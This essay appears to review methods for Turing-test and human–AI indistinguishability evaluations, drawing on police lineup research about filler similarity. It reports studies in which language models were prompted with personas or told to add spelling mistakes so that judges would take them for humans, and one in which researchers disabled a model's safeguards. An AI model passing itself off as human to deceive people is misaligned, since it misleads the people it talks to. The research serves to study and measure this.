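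A classifier can stand in for the uninformed judges at lower cost. Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (*SurfacePrint*, 2026) trained one on 97 features of punctuation, spacing, markup and code formatting. They tested it on 17 language models released between December 2022 and May 2026, using technical questions, simple explanations and stories. Given a random AI text and a random human text, the classifier rated the AI text as more machine-like about 98% of the time, averaged over the models. When the researchers removed all spaces and line breaks, it still did so 89% of the time.

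This problem persists in better models. With spacing removed, the figure was 73% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97% for the much newer GPT-5.4 mini. Much of the signal seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In five model families, the average rose from 77% before that training to 92% after. These models were answering ordinary prompts, though, and an AI told to pass as human in a chat would probably use less markup.

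Some surface cues come from how the texts were prepared rather than from either writer. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of human and AI scientific writing that researchers use to test AI detectors. In three of them, the human abstracts still had the line breaks of their source files, while the AI abstracts were unbroken blocks straight from the model. In one collection, checking for a double space was enough to classify 99% of the abstracts correctly. That cue came from how somebody had copied the files, but a reader might conclude that the AI's prose was easy to recognise.

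A classifier used for this check must be able to detect the cue. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained two language models on these three collections. One model kept line breaks when it converted text into the units it processes and scored at least 0.995 out of 1. The other discarded line breaks and scored between 0.69 and 0.77. An evaluator who used only the second model could easily miss the problem.

### Which judges pick up which cues

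Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues report the largest comparison of human and AI judges in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, whose latest version (2025) covers 72,191 tests. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks: captioning images, associating words, holding a conversation, naming an image's main colour, naming objects, and moving the eyes over a picture. In most tests, one of 1,916 human judges saw a single answer or conversation and said whether each source was human or machine.

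The researchers also trained simple AI judges, most of which converted answers into lists of numbers and drew a straight boundary between the human and machine ones. Several of these judges lacked information, much as a mock witness does. The one for captions was not given the images, so it could not check whether a caption was accurate. The one for conversations was given one sentence at a time, so it could not detect a speaker losing track of the conversation. The table gives the percentage of answers each kind of judge labelled correctly.

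| Task | Human judges, human answers | Human judges, AI answers | Simple AI judge, human answers | Simple AI judge, AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Naming objects | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

The AI judge also did much better on word associations, while people did better on colours. Part of the AI judges' advantage came from training on many labelled examples. When the researchers gave these judges only as many examples as people had received in a feedback experiment, people did better than them on captions and about as well on conversations.

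The AI and human judges also disagreed about which systems were easy to detect. Of the conversation models the AI judge evaluated, Blenderbot was the easiest for the AI to detect and the hardest for humans. A classifier can therefore show that a cue exists without showing that people use it. The morphing experiments found the same gap between mock witnesses and eyewitnesses.

These AI judges may have used more than surface features. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared basic properties such as punctuation, word length and sentence length, and found no feature or set of features that reliably separated people from machines across the tasks. This seems to conflict with the results from *SurfacePrint*, perhaps because many of the AI models were old and the tasks left little room for layout. A one-word answer has no paragraphs, and the rules for human captions forbade special characters.

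People who read a conversation can identify the AI almost as well as people who took part in it. Rathi and colleagues gave 50 students 50 transcripts each from earlier Turing tests. The students were right 60% of the time and the original judges 64%, a difference that was not significant. The students couldn't see how long replies took, so reply delays probably gave the original judges little help, at least after the researchers had made the AI's delays proportional to the length of its messages.

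These judges mostly reported social and stylistic cues. They gave an odd tone, formality and perfect grammar as reasons for a verdict of "AI", and an informal tone as a reason for "human". Such cues are easy to fake. When the researchers told GPT-4o to write informally and make spelling mistakes, the judges called it human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the real humans. When the researchers told it little more than to pass as human, the figure was 30%. GPT-4o, used as a judge, called the informal version human even more often, 95% of the time, and its overall accuracy was 49%.

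Later AI judges are more accurate but can be fooled in the same way. *Inverse Turing Bench* gave judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party tests and asked which conversation was with a human. The original human judges had been right in about 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78%, and the commercial detector GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in text, reached 89%. When the AI in the transcript had instructions to play a character, Opus's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and the human judges' from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero's barely changed. But GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Opus identified it every time.

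The benchmark also includes something close to an uninformed judge, a classifier that used only the frequencies of the AI's and humans' words. It was right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the full dialogues, reached 78%. Something in the text beyond word frequencies therefore gave the AI away, but these two results don't show whether it was substance or a more complicated feature of style.

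Surface cues may exist even when a search finds none. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detector would scan the result. In 1,999 comparisons, judges picked the warned writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time, although the two groups' pieces did not differ on any feature that Tabach measured. The judges may have noticed something that Tabach did not measure. But the significance test treated every comparison as independent, and with so few writers, one or two whose pieces seemed especially human could have produced the gap.

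### Making the surface the same

If uninformed judges can find the AI, the evaluator can give every panel member the same format by removing markup, standardising spacing and punctuation, limiting the length of replies and controlling the delay before each one.

Reformatting works well when the cue comes from processing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy replaced line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. In the three faulty collections, the score of a classifier using 27 surface features fell from between 0.95 and 1.00 to about 0.74. In the other seven, it hardly changed. Three of those seven differed between classes in average word length, a strong cue that reformatting can't remove. Grammatical differences can also survive reformatting. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using linguistic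 features separated human and AI texts well in every kind of writing tested, with scores above 0.9 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

Length and timing are harder to equalise in a live conversation. In a live test, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues limited the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and delayed them to imitate typing. Differences in length and timing remained, and judges identified the AI every time. The judges may have relied on another cue, because the model sometimes said it was an AI when asked a personal or unsafe question. In a follow-up with a Llama 3 model whose safeguards the researchers had disabled, judges no longer identified the AI every time.

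Equalising can also remove a real difference. If an AI explains more fully than people do, a word limit hides part of what someone evaluating reasoning may want to measure. In some of their recorded conversations, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues drew a target length from real human messages and cut longer AI replies at a suitable punctuation mark. This matches the lengths but can cut off the end of an argument.

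Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found a similar drawback when they tried to make AI replies on social media harder to detect. They had nine models imitate particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. In one experiment, they generated 20 candidate replies to each post and chose the one that a classifier rated least machine-like. This made the AI harder to detect, but the chosen replies were further in meaning from what the real users had written. After the researchers had tried several such methods, a classifier could still identify the AI text with 70–80% accuracy, largely from its emotional tone. An evaluator who keeps rewriting an AI's answers until they blend in may end up testing answers that differ in meaning from the originals.

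If the evaluator edits only the AI's replies, a clipped ending or an unusually regular delay may give the AI away, much as morphing left marks on the fillers' photographs but not on the suspect's. The evaluator should therefore process everyone's replies the same way. Adding spelling mistakes to the AI's replies is a particularly poor way to make them match the others, because judges may take the mistakes as proof that the writer is human, as they did with the informal version of GPT-4o. Removing mistakes from all the replies is safer if spelling is irrelevant to the test.

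Voznyuk and Grabovoy used a placebo to separate the effect of a format from the effect of editing. They gave AI-written texts the line breaks and punctuation typical of the human texts in the same collection, without changing any words. As the placebo, they reformatted the same texts in the style typical of the AI ones. In the three faulty collections, the human format reversed 42–58% of one public detector's correct decisions, beyond the share the placebo reversed.

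An evaluator could do the same with a panel by preparing an original version, an equalised version, and a placebo version edited just as heavily but with the suspicious cue left in. Each version would go to new groups of uninformed judges and real judges. If equalising reduces the uninformed judges to guessing but the real judges still find the AI, the cues that the check covered cannot explain their success. If the real judges are also reduced to guessing, but those who see the placebo version still find the AI, the cue or something removed along with it was probably responsible. The evaluator would then have to decide whether what the editing removed was part of the property under test.

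## How fillers are selected, and what similarity does to accuracy

Making everyone in a lineup look alike removes cues that give the suspect away, but it can also remove the differences an eyewitness needs to recognise the culprit. Police therefore have to decide which features the fillers should share with the suspect and which should vary. They can match fillers to the suspect's appearance or to the eyewitness's description of the culprit.

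### Matching to the suspect or to the description

Most American police match fillers to the suspect. Malpass and colleagues cite a survey in which police reported doing so over 80% of the time. *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports that as many as a third of US departments look for fillers who resemble the suspect as closely as possible. Matching to the suspect is convenient because the officer already has the suspect's photograph and doesn't need a witness's description. It also sounds fair, since a suspect among lookalikes seems unlikely to stand out.

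But matching fillers to the suspect can make him stand out. In studies that Malpass and colleagues describe, the psychologist Wogalter and several co-workers found that it can make him the "prototype", the most typical face in the group. Suppose each of five fillers shares four of the suspect's five main features, and each lacks a different one. Each feature then appears on five of the six faces, but only the suspect has all five. Someone who never saw the crime could find him by looking for the face that the others resemble.

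Matching to the description avoids this problem because no lineup member serves as the model for the rest. The psychologists Luus and Wells argued in 1991, as Lindsay and two co-authors recount (1994), that an innocent suspect runs no undue risk when everyone in the lineup fits the description, because the eyewitness has no reason to prefer him to the others. The method also covers the features that matter most for fairness, which are the ones the eyewitness reported to the police. The eyewitness certainly remembers these, so if only the suspect has them, the eyewitness can pick him without recognising his face.

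### Gaps in the description

Many witness descriptions are too vague to help much in choosing fillers. Malpass and colleagues give the example of a white man aged 20 to 30, of average height, with brown hair and brown eyes, wearing jeans and a black T-shirt. That description may be accurate, but it fits many men who look nothing like one another. Malpass and colleagues would start from the description if it is useful, then supplement it with similarity to the suspect.

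Descriptions also leave out what people take for granted. Lindsay and colleagues call these omissions "default values". An eyewitness who saw a clean-shaven man may not think to mention that he had no beard. The police could then put a clean-shaven suspect among five bearded fillers who all fit the description.

Sometimes the suspect doesn't fit the eyewitness's description, perhaps because the police found him through other evidence. In an example from Wells and colleagues, the eyewitness describes a man in his early twenties with a protruding chin, but the suspect is 32 and has a slightly receding chin. He would stand out among fillers who fit the description. Wells and colleagues recommend matching the fillers to the suspect on the features where he differs from the description, and to the description on everything else. In this example, the fillers should look about 32 and have receding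 chins.

They worry less about an unusual feature of the suspect that the eyewitness never mentioned, because every filler will have some peculiarity too. In doubtful cases, they would let mock witnesses decide.

In *Modeling face similarity in police lineups*, Shen, Colloff and colleagues (2022) suggest a better wording of the rule, which is to choose fillers whom the eyewitness would have described the same way. A man with a large facial tattoo technically fits "clean-shaven white man in his early thirties with short brown hair", but hardly anyone would describe him that way. This wording would also exclude the bearded fillers.

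### Why the other features should vary

An eyewitness who remembers a face knows more about it than the description contains. They may recognise the spacing of the eyes or the shape of the nose without being able to describe it, but this helps only if the lineup members differ in those features. An eyewitness with no real memory of the face gains nothing from these differences, because they don't know which features to look for.

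If every filler were a clone of the suspect, the lineup would be perfectly fair, because mock witnesses could only choose at random. But it would be useless, because even an eyewitness with a perfect memory would have to guess.

Colloff and colleagues turned this argument into a simple model. Each face has 20 features, and each feature has five possible settings, such as five eye colours. The eyewitness remembers all 20 of the culprit's features and mentions five to the police. A filler who fits the description matches the eyewitness's memory on those five features and, by chance, on an average of three of the other 15, or eight in all. The culprit matches on all 20. Each feature adds random noise with a variance of 1, so the total for a face has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. The culprit's lead of 12 matches over the average filler is about 2.7 standard deviations.

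If the police choose fillers who share eight of the culprit's 15 undescribed features, the fillers have 13 matches and the culprit's lead shrinks to 1.6 standard deviations. The lead grows to 3.4 standard deviations if the fillers share none of those 15.

Suppose the culprit has blue eyes, which the eyewitness remembers but did not mention. If the suspect is innocent, the suspect and a filler each have a one in five chance of having blue eyes, whether the filler was chosen to share the suspect's eye colour or to have a different one. A filler chosen to share it has blue eyes whenever the suspect does. A filler chosen to have a different colour can have blue eyes only if the suspect does not, which happens four times in five. That filler then has a one in four chance of blue eyes, so the overall chance is 4/5 × 1/4, or one in five.

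In the model, making fillers resemble an innocent suspect does not make them match the eyewitness's memory any better, so it gives the suspect no extra protection. This implies that, from a pool of people who all fit the description, the police should choose those who look least like the suspect.

### Experiments on similarity

In *What Price Justice?*, Lindsay and Wells (1980) investigated how many correct identifications are lost by using fair lineups. They staged a crime in front of 96 unsuspecting eyewitnesses (90 according to a US Justice Department record) and prepared four lineups of six photographs. Two contained the culprit, and two contained an innocent suspect who resembled him. In each pair, one lineup had high-similarity fillers and the other had low-similarity fillers.

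High similarity reduced picks of the culprit, but it reduced picks of the innocent suspect much more. A pick from a fair lineup was therefore better evidence of guilt, and Lindsay and Wells judged the loss of convictions to be rather small. The experiment was too small to measure that loss precisely. If the eyewitnesses were divided evenly, about 24 saw each lineup, and a difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points. Wells and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that well-chosen fillers do not reduce identifications of the culprit at all, which goes further than the original finding.

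Colloff and colleagues ran two much larger experiments, with 10,559 and 9,173 participants. Each participant watched a video of a man stealing a laptop, played Tetris for five minutes and viewed one lineup of six photographs. The researchers had collected 328 photographs, mostly from US prison databases, of men who fitted a general description of the thief. They chose one man of average resemblance to the thief as the innocent suspect and sorted the other 327 into thirds by similarity.

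In one experiment, they sorted the fillers by similarity to the suspect in the lineup, whether that was the culprit or the innocent man. Police could do this too. In the other, they sorted the fillers by similarity to the culprit in every lineup. Police with an innocent suspect could not do this, because they would not know what the culprit looked like, but it is a useful test of the theory. The table gives the pooled results from the supplement by Colloff and colleagues.

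| Similarity of fillers | Culprit present: picked the culprit | Culprit present: picked a filler | Culprit absent: picked the innocent suspect | Culprit absent: picked a filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the suspect: low | 64% | 9% | 5% | 32% |
| To the suspect: medium | 61% | 13% | 5% | 29% |
| To the suspect: high | 52% | 20% | 5% | 39% |
| To the culprit: low | 62% | 9% | 10% | 23% |
| To the culprit: medium | 59% | 13% | 5% | 32% |
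| To the culprit: high | 49% | 22% | 3% | 43% |

When the researchers sorted fillers by similarity to the suspect, the least similar fillers gave the best result. Eyewitnesses picked the culprit 12 percentage points more often than with the most similar fillers, and the innocent suspect's risk of being picked stayed at 5%. When the researchers sorted fillers by similarity to the culprit, eyewitnesses again picked the culprit more often with dissimilar fillers. But they also picked the innocent suspect roughly three times as often, since he now matched their memory better than the fillers did.

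Contrary to the model, fillers in culprit-absent lineups who closely resembled the innocent suspect were picked more often than the other fillers, although both groups should have matched the eyewitness's memory equally well. Colloff and colleagues could not explain this. Men who looked like the innocent suspect also tended to look slightly more like the culprit, which may account for some of the extra picks.

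The innocent suspect in these experiments had only an average resemblance to the culprit. According to the model, dissimilar fillers raise the risk to an innocent man who looks like the culprit and lower it for one who does not, so the overall risk should stay about the same. Colloff and colleagues point out that showing a lineup in good light would also raise the risk to lookalikes, but that this is no reason to use poor light.

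That reply works only if the resemblance is a coincidence. Police who find a suspect through a composite sketch or a publicised photograph have selected him for his resemblance to the culprit. Shen and colleagues accept that dissimilar fillers would put such a suspect in greater danger, but add that similar fillers would not make the lineup safe. They say police should avoid using an eyewitness at all unless they have independent evidence against the suspect.

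This may also explain why similar fillers protected the innocent suspect in the 1980 experiment. Lindsay and Wells had chosen him because he looked like the culprit. Wells and colleagues cite the experiment when they discuss lineups in which only the suspect fits the description, which are different from lineups whose fillers look unlike the suspect but still fit the description.

Shen and colleagues repeated the test with different materials. Each of 1,276 people completed six trials, in which they saw a face for three seconds, played a game for a minute and then viewed a lineup of six. To vary similarity, the researchers blended 20%, 40% or 60% of the suspect's face into each filler's. As the blend increased, picks of the culprit fell from 39% to 34% and then 25%. Picks of the innocent suspect were 8%, 6% and 6%, which did not differ significantly. Even the weakest blend made the fillers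 more like the suspect than ordinary description-matched fillers would be, so the experiment supports avoiding close lookalikes more than it supports seeking out the least similar people.

Fairer lineups have not produced more accurate results in every study. Malpass and colleagues mention one by Tredoux that used a computer measure of facial similarity. Lineups with low similarity scored poorly on the mock-witness measures of bias and effective size, yet eyewitnesses who viewed them were more accurate at both picking the culprit and rejecting lineups without him.

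### ROC curves

When one lineup produces more picks of both the culprit and the innocent suspect, it is harder to say which lineup is better. Eyewitnesses may be worse at telling the two people apart, or more willing to choose. In *Blackstone and the Balance of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, Clark uses detection theory to explain the difference. An eyewitness who demands a closer match before choosing will make fewer false identifications but miss more culprits. This stricter standard changes the mix of errors without giving the eyewitness better information.

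Researchers use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to separate discriminability from willingness to choose. Eyewitnesses rate their confidence in their choices. Researchers first count only the most confident choices and plot the share of culprits picked against the share of innocent suspects picked. They then add slightly less confident choices and plot another point, repeating this until they have counted every choice. If one procedure's curve lies above another's, that procedure yields more culprit identifications at the same rate of false identifications.

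Suppose that witnesses pick 60% of culprits and 10% of innocent suspects from lineup A, but 50% of culprits and 5% of innocent suspects from lineup B. Counting only the more confident choices from lineup A might reduce its false identifications to 5%. If those choices still include 55% of culprits, A is the better lineup, and its higher error rate came from witnesses' greater willingness to choose.

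The ROC curve for a lineup ends at a false identification rate well below 1, because in a fair lineup of six, even eyewitnesses who always choose somebody will pick an innocent suspect only about one time in six. Researchers therefore compare the area under each procedure's curve only over the range of false identification rates that all the curves cover.

On this measure, discriminability in the experiments by Colloff and colleagues was higher when the fillers were less similar to the suspect (*p* = 0.023). When the researchers sorted the fillers by similarity to the culprit instead, discriminability was higher with more similar fillers (*p* = 0.01). Both tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and the researchers pooled three runs of each experiment because single runs were too noisy. The evidence that similarity changes discriminability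 is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changes how often eyewitnesses pick the culprit.

### Drawing guesses away and improving discriminability

Fillers draw guesses away from an innocent suspect, which researchers call "filler siphoning", but they can also draw choices away from a guilty one. In the experiment that varied how similar the fillers were to the culprit, going from the least to the most similar fillers cut picks of the innocent suspect from 10% to 3% and picks of the culprit from 62% to 49%.

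Siphoning need not make eyewitnesses any better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. In the feature model, the guilty suspect's lead over the fillers exceeds the innocent suspect's by 2.7 standard deviations whether or not the fillers resemble the culprit. With similar fillers, the guilty suspect leads by 1.6 and the innocent suspect trails by 1.1. With dissimilar fillers, the guilty suspect leads by 3.4 and the innocent suspect by 0.7.

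The diagnostic-feature account, which Wixted and Mickes proposed in 2014, explains how fillers could change discriminability itself. A feature that everyone in the lineup shares cannot help a witness identify the culprit, so giving it weight only adds noise to the decision. Witnesses who see all the faces together can notice the shared features and ignore them. In the model, ignoring shared features raises the difference between guilty and innocent suspects from 2.7 to 4.0 when fillers resemble the culprit, but only to 3.1 when they do not.

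Colloff, Wade and Strange tested this account in 2016 with 8,925 people. The culprit in their video had a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. The suspect in every lineup had it too, whether guilty or innocent, so it couldn't help people tell the two apart. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had the feature, while in the fair ones the researchers used three techniques that police use to stop such a suspect from standing out. The unfair lineups made people more willing to pick the suspect and clearly worse at telling innocent suspects from guilty ones. People's choices from the unfair lineups were also less accurate at every level of confidence.

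Smith, Wells and two other psychologists disputed the explanation in 2018. They agreed that similar fillers make lineups more useful in practice but denied that such fillers improve memory performance. They attributed the benefit to siphoning, in which fillers draw choices away from the suspect. A culprit usually matches an eyewitness's memory better than any filler does, so good fillers should draw more choices away from innocent suspects than from guilty ones. Colloff, Wade, Strange and Wixted replied that siphoning does not predict a change in discriminability.

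The two sides are partly talking about different things. An ROC curve measures how well a procedure sorts guilty suspects from innocent ones, and this can improve even when what eyewitnesses remember stays the same. Researchers can tell whether eyewitnesses are using their memories better only with a model of how eyewitnesses choose.

Shen and colleagues compared several such models. They favour the ensemble model, in which the eyewitness finds the face that matches best and judges how far it stands out from the lineup average. Subtracting the average automatically discounts the features that all the faces share. If a face has *n* features, any two lineup members share *m* of them, and the lineup has *k* people, the separation between guilty and innocent suspects is √((*n* − *m*)(1 − 1/*k*)). With 20 features and six people, the separation is 3.5 standard deviations when members share only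 the five described features, 3.2 when they share eight, 2.7 when they share eleven, and zero when they are clones who share all 20.

The main rival model assumes that eyewitnesses judge the best-matching face without regard to the others. Both models fitted the data about equally well. But when Shen and colleagues let the rival model's estimate of the separation vary, the estimate rose as the fillers became less similar, both in the earlier data (*p* = 0.047) and in the blending experiment (*p* = 0.039), which the rival model does not explain.

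The ensemble model usually predicts that discriminability will improve as a lineup gets larger, but two studies found an improvement from one person to two and no significant gain from there up to twelve. Shen and colleagues suggest that eyewitnesses may compare the best-matching face with only one other, or that attention spreads too thinly over a large group.

### Match what the claim specifies and let the rest vary

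Colloff and colleagues do not think their results should change police policy yet. Their advice to seek out the least similar fillers rests mainly on one culprit and one innocent suspect. The case for avoiding close lookalikes is stronger, because both sets of experiments support it and because nobody can pick the culprit out of a group of clones. Police should match fillers on what the eyewitness described, or would have mentioned if it had been different, and let everything else vary.

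In a human–AI comparison, the claim being tested serves the same purpose as the witness's description in a lineup. If the claim is about fluent adult speakers, the comparison humans should be fluent adult speakers who vary normally in other ways, rather than people chosen because they write like the AI. Applying the lineup findings this way is an inference from research on faces.

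## How the choice of humans raises or lowers apparent indistinguishability

A judge in a three-party Turing test compares the AI with one person, so the AI's win rate depends on that person too. Even if the AI stays the same, its win rate will rise if evaluators recruit people who come across as less human and fall if they recruit people who come across as more human.

### A simple model of the win rate

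Suppose every participant gives the judge some impression of humanness, and the judge picks whoever gives the stronger one. Impressions vary because people differ, and because the same person does better in some conversations than in others. Let the impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, for the AI as well as for the humans. The difference between two independent impressions then has a standard deviation of √2, which gives

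AI's win rate = Φ((AI mean − human mean)/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Psychologists have used models like this for paired comparisons since the 1920s.

| Average impression the comparison humans give | AI's win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation less human than the AI | 76% |
| 0.5 less human | 64% |
| Equal to the AI | 50% |
| 0.5 more human | 36% |
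| 1 more human | 24% |

The AI is the same in every row, but an evaluator who saw only the second might report that the AI seems more human than people do, and one who saw only the fourth might report that judges can still identify it.

The choice of humans matters most when the AI and the humans seem about equally human. An AI that trails by three standard deviations wins about 2% of its games, and using humans who seem half a standard deviation less human would raise that only to about 4%. The gap was roughly this large at the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, in the mid-2000s, so the choice of humans made little difference. Even hidden humans who were not native English speakers came across better than the machines.

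An AI can also win 50% of its games because the comparison humans are a mixed group. Suppose half of them seem two standard deviations more human than the AI, and the other half two standard deviations less. The AI would win 8% of its games against the first half and 92% against the second, or 50% overall. That is the rate guessing would produce, even though judges would notice a clear difference in almost every game. Evaluators should therefore report win rates for separate groups of comparison humans as well as the overall rate.

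The model puts humanness on a single scale and treats all judges as alike. Real judges have different ideas of how people and machines behave, so a new group of judges can change the averages even if the participants stay the same.

### The same AI systems with two groups of people

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the same five-minute test with two groups. One was 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, with an average age of 21, who took part for course credit. The other was 158 people, with an average age of 39, from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They released these two studies as a preprint in 2025, and the version that *PNAS* published in May 2026 adds a longer replication.

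Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the comparison human, in random order. The judge wrote first in each chat, then the two parties took turns, with a limit of 300 characters per message. Judges could end a game early, and they gave their confidence and reasons with each verdict. The two studies produced 1,023 games, which typically lasted about four minutes and eight messages.

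The humans and the AI had the same goal. In the public version of the game, UC San Diego tells hidden participants to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the AI's basic prompt included the same instruction. The prompt also included recent news and facts that all the participants would know, such as the payment for the Prolific study or the current psychology courses. Some of the AI systems also received a "persona" prompt instructing them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

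The table gives the win rates in each group. The last column uses the model to convert the difference into standard deviations of humanness.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Shift in the AI's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 0.3 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 0.7 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 0.6 |
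| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 0.4 |

All six systems did better among the Prolific workers, by about half a standard deviation on average. Each system's shift has a margin of error of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, so the true shift could be the same for all six.

That shift is large enough to change the conclusions. With the persona, LLaMa's win rate was significantly above 50% among Prolific workers but did not differ significantly from 50% among undergraduates, so the overall figure of 56% describes neither group well. Without the persona, the win rates of both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were significantly below 50% among undergraduates but not among Prolific workers. A team that tested only undergraduates would have reported that these two versions failed, but it might have reported that they passed if it had tested only Prolific workers.

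### What could explain the difference

Every participant was both a judge and a comparison human, so the judges changed along with the comparison humans. The AI's prompts also changed slightly. The results therefore don't establish that Prolific workers are easier for an AI to beat. The undergraduates may have been better judges, seemed more human, or found each other easier to recognise.

Jones and Bergen suggest the last of these. Students at the same university could ask each other about campus slang or where to have lunch. The AI had the course list but presumably knew much less about student life.

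Some other explanations fit the data less well. More guessing by judges would push every win rate toward 50%, which could account for ELIZA's rise from 18% to 27% but not for LLaMa's rise from 45% to 65%. The choice of questions doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Undergraduates asked more about logic and mathematics, and Prolific workers asked more about emotions and taboo subjects, but the undergraduates were more accurate with every type of question except one. Judges' age, knowledge of language models and use of chatbots didn't consistently predict their accuracy within the two groups, although the undergraduates were too close in age to test the effect of age well.

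The systems without a persona gained about as much among Prolific workers as those with one, so the teenage persona can't be the main reason for the gain. It might still have helped, because its slang would blend in among undergraduates but stand out among people with an average age of 39, perhaps as a sign of a real person.

### A design that would separate judges from comparison humans

To find out whether the judges or the comparison humans matter, an evaluator would recruit both from each population and run all four combinations with the same AI and prompt. The table shows what each explanation predicts for LLaMa with its persona. Jones and Bergen ran only the first and last combinations.

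| Judges | Comparison humans | Observed | If the humans cause the gap | If the judges cause it | If shared student life causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | Undergraduates | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Not run | 65% | 45% | 65% |
| Prolific workers | Undergraduates | Not run | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| Prolific workers | Prolific workers | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

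About 100 games in each combination would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 65%. The true answer is probably a mixture, and detecting a difference half that size would take nearly 400 games per combination. Both figures assume that the games are independent, so an evaluator would need more games if each participant plays several rounds.

A much easier way to run part of this design is to have new judges read finished transcripts, as Rathi and colleagues did, which changes the judges but keeps the comparison humans fixed. When the readers came from the same population as the original judges, their verdicts agreed with the originals 68% of the time. In an earlier study by the same research group, with readers from a different population, they agreed only 55% of the time. Readers were 16 percentage points less accurate than the original judges in the earlier study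 and 4 points less accurate in the later one.

So the judges' background probably matters on its own, though some doubt remains because the two studies used different conversations. An evaluator could remove that doubt by showing the same games to readers from both populations, using the transcripts that Jones and Bergen have made public. Reading cannot reproduce the whole effect, because a Prolific worker who reads a student's conversation sees the questions another student asked instead of choosing what to ask.

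### The 15-minute replication

Jones and Bergen ran a third study because critics could object that five minutes gave judges too little time. It had 205 new Prolific workers and 396 games, each lasting the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's result was only just significantly above 50% after correction for multiple tests. Both language models still passed by the researchers' standard, which was that judges should not identify the human significantly more often than chance.

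The extra time may have helped the judges a little. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games among Prolific workers, and ELIZA 27%, so both fell by about ten percentage points. Neither drop is significant on its own, and the new workers may instead have been better judges or seemed more human. The difference between GPT-4.5's 76% and GPT-5's 59% is even harder to interpret, because the model, the time limit and the people all changed.

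### Choosing the AI's best persona

Jones and Bergen first ran an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, then chose the persona and the two models that had done best. They did not select the comparison humans by performance or give them a persona.

The main studies used new games, so lucky results in the exploratory study cannot have inflated the final win rates. But those rates compare the best combination the researchers had found with ordinary participants. This fairly tests whether a well-prompted model can pass as human, though it is weaker evidence that a model is more human than people are.

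The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. In the statistical model, this moves the AI from 0.5 standard deviations below the comparison humans to 0.9 above them. Jones and Bergen say that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Bergen, as quoted by UC San Diego, thinks the AI models may be able to seem human without being able to work out how to do so.

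Jones and Bergen also argue that a model cannot win through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it meets. I would accept this only if those people used the same tricks. Linguistic style was the most common type of reason judges gave, at 27%, so a model coached in casual style could beat uncoached people on style alone.

An evaluator could test whether the persona instructions explain the AI's lead by giving them to half of the comparison humans and seeing whether the lead shrinks. It might not, since people playing a part can sound false.

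Selecting individual outputs can have an even larger effect. Suppose an AI's answers sound as human as people's and vary just as much. Judges would then rate a random AI answer as more human than a random person's answer half the time. If the evaluator keeps the most human-sounding of five AI answers, the AI will win five times in six, because each of the six answers is equally likely to sound the most human. The AI will win only one time in six if its single answer is compared with the most human-sounding of five people's answers. These figures assume that the evaluator and the judges agree about which answers sound human, and the effect is smaller when they don't.

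### Humans whom judges take for machines

Judges sometimes decide that a real person is a machine. Researchers call this the confederate effect, because the organisers of the Loebner Prize contest called the hidden humans "confederates". *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* (Shah and Henry, 2005) reports a study in which 99 children and adults read transcripts from the 2003 contest. The readers recognised the winning chatbot, Jabberwock, as a machine, but they also took some of the humans for machines. In the contest itself, two hidden humans had each been rated "definitely a machine" by two judges.

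Warwick and Shah, in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, describe similar mistakes in tests they ran at Bletchley Park in 2012 and the Royal Society in 2014. They asked the hidden humans to be themselves but keep their identities private, and gave them no payment or other incentive. One participant told the judge that they had no name, could not recall going to school or work, and had no plans for the weekend. The judge decided they were a machine. The participant may have had little interest in the game or followed the privacy instruction too strictly.

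Other mistakes came from a lack of shared background. Warwick, who took part as a hidden human, referred to an old British sitcom that one judge did not recognise, and that judge was certain he was a machine. None of the six judges who talked to him called him human. In another conversation, a teenage girl misjudged an adult man who had mentioned a film she didn't seem to know.

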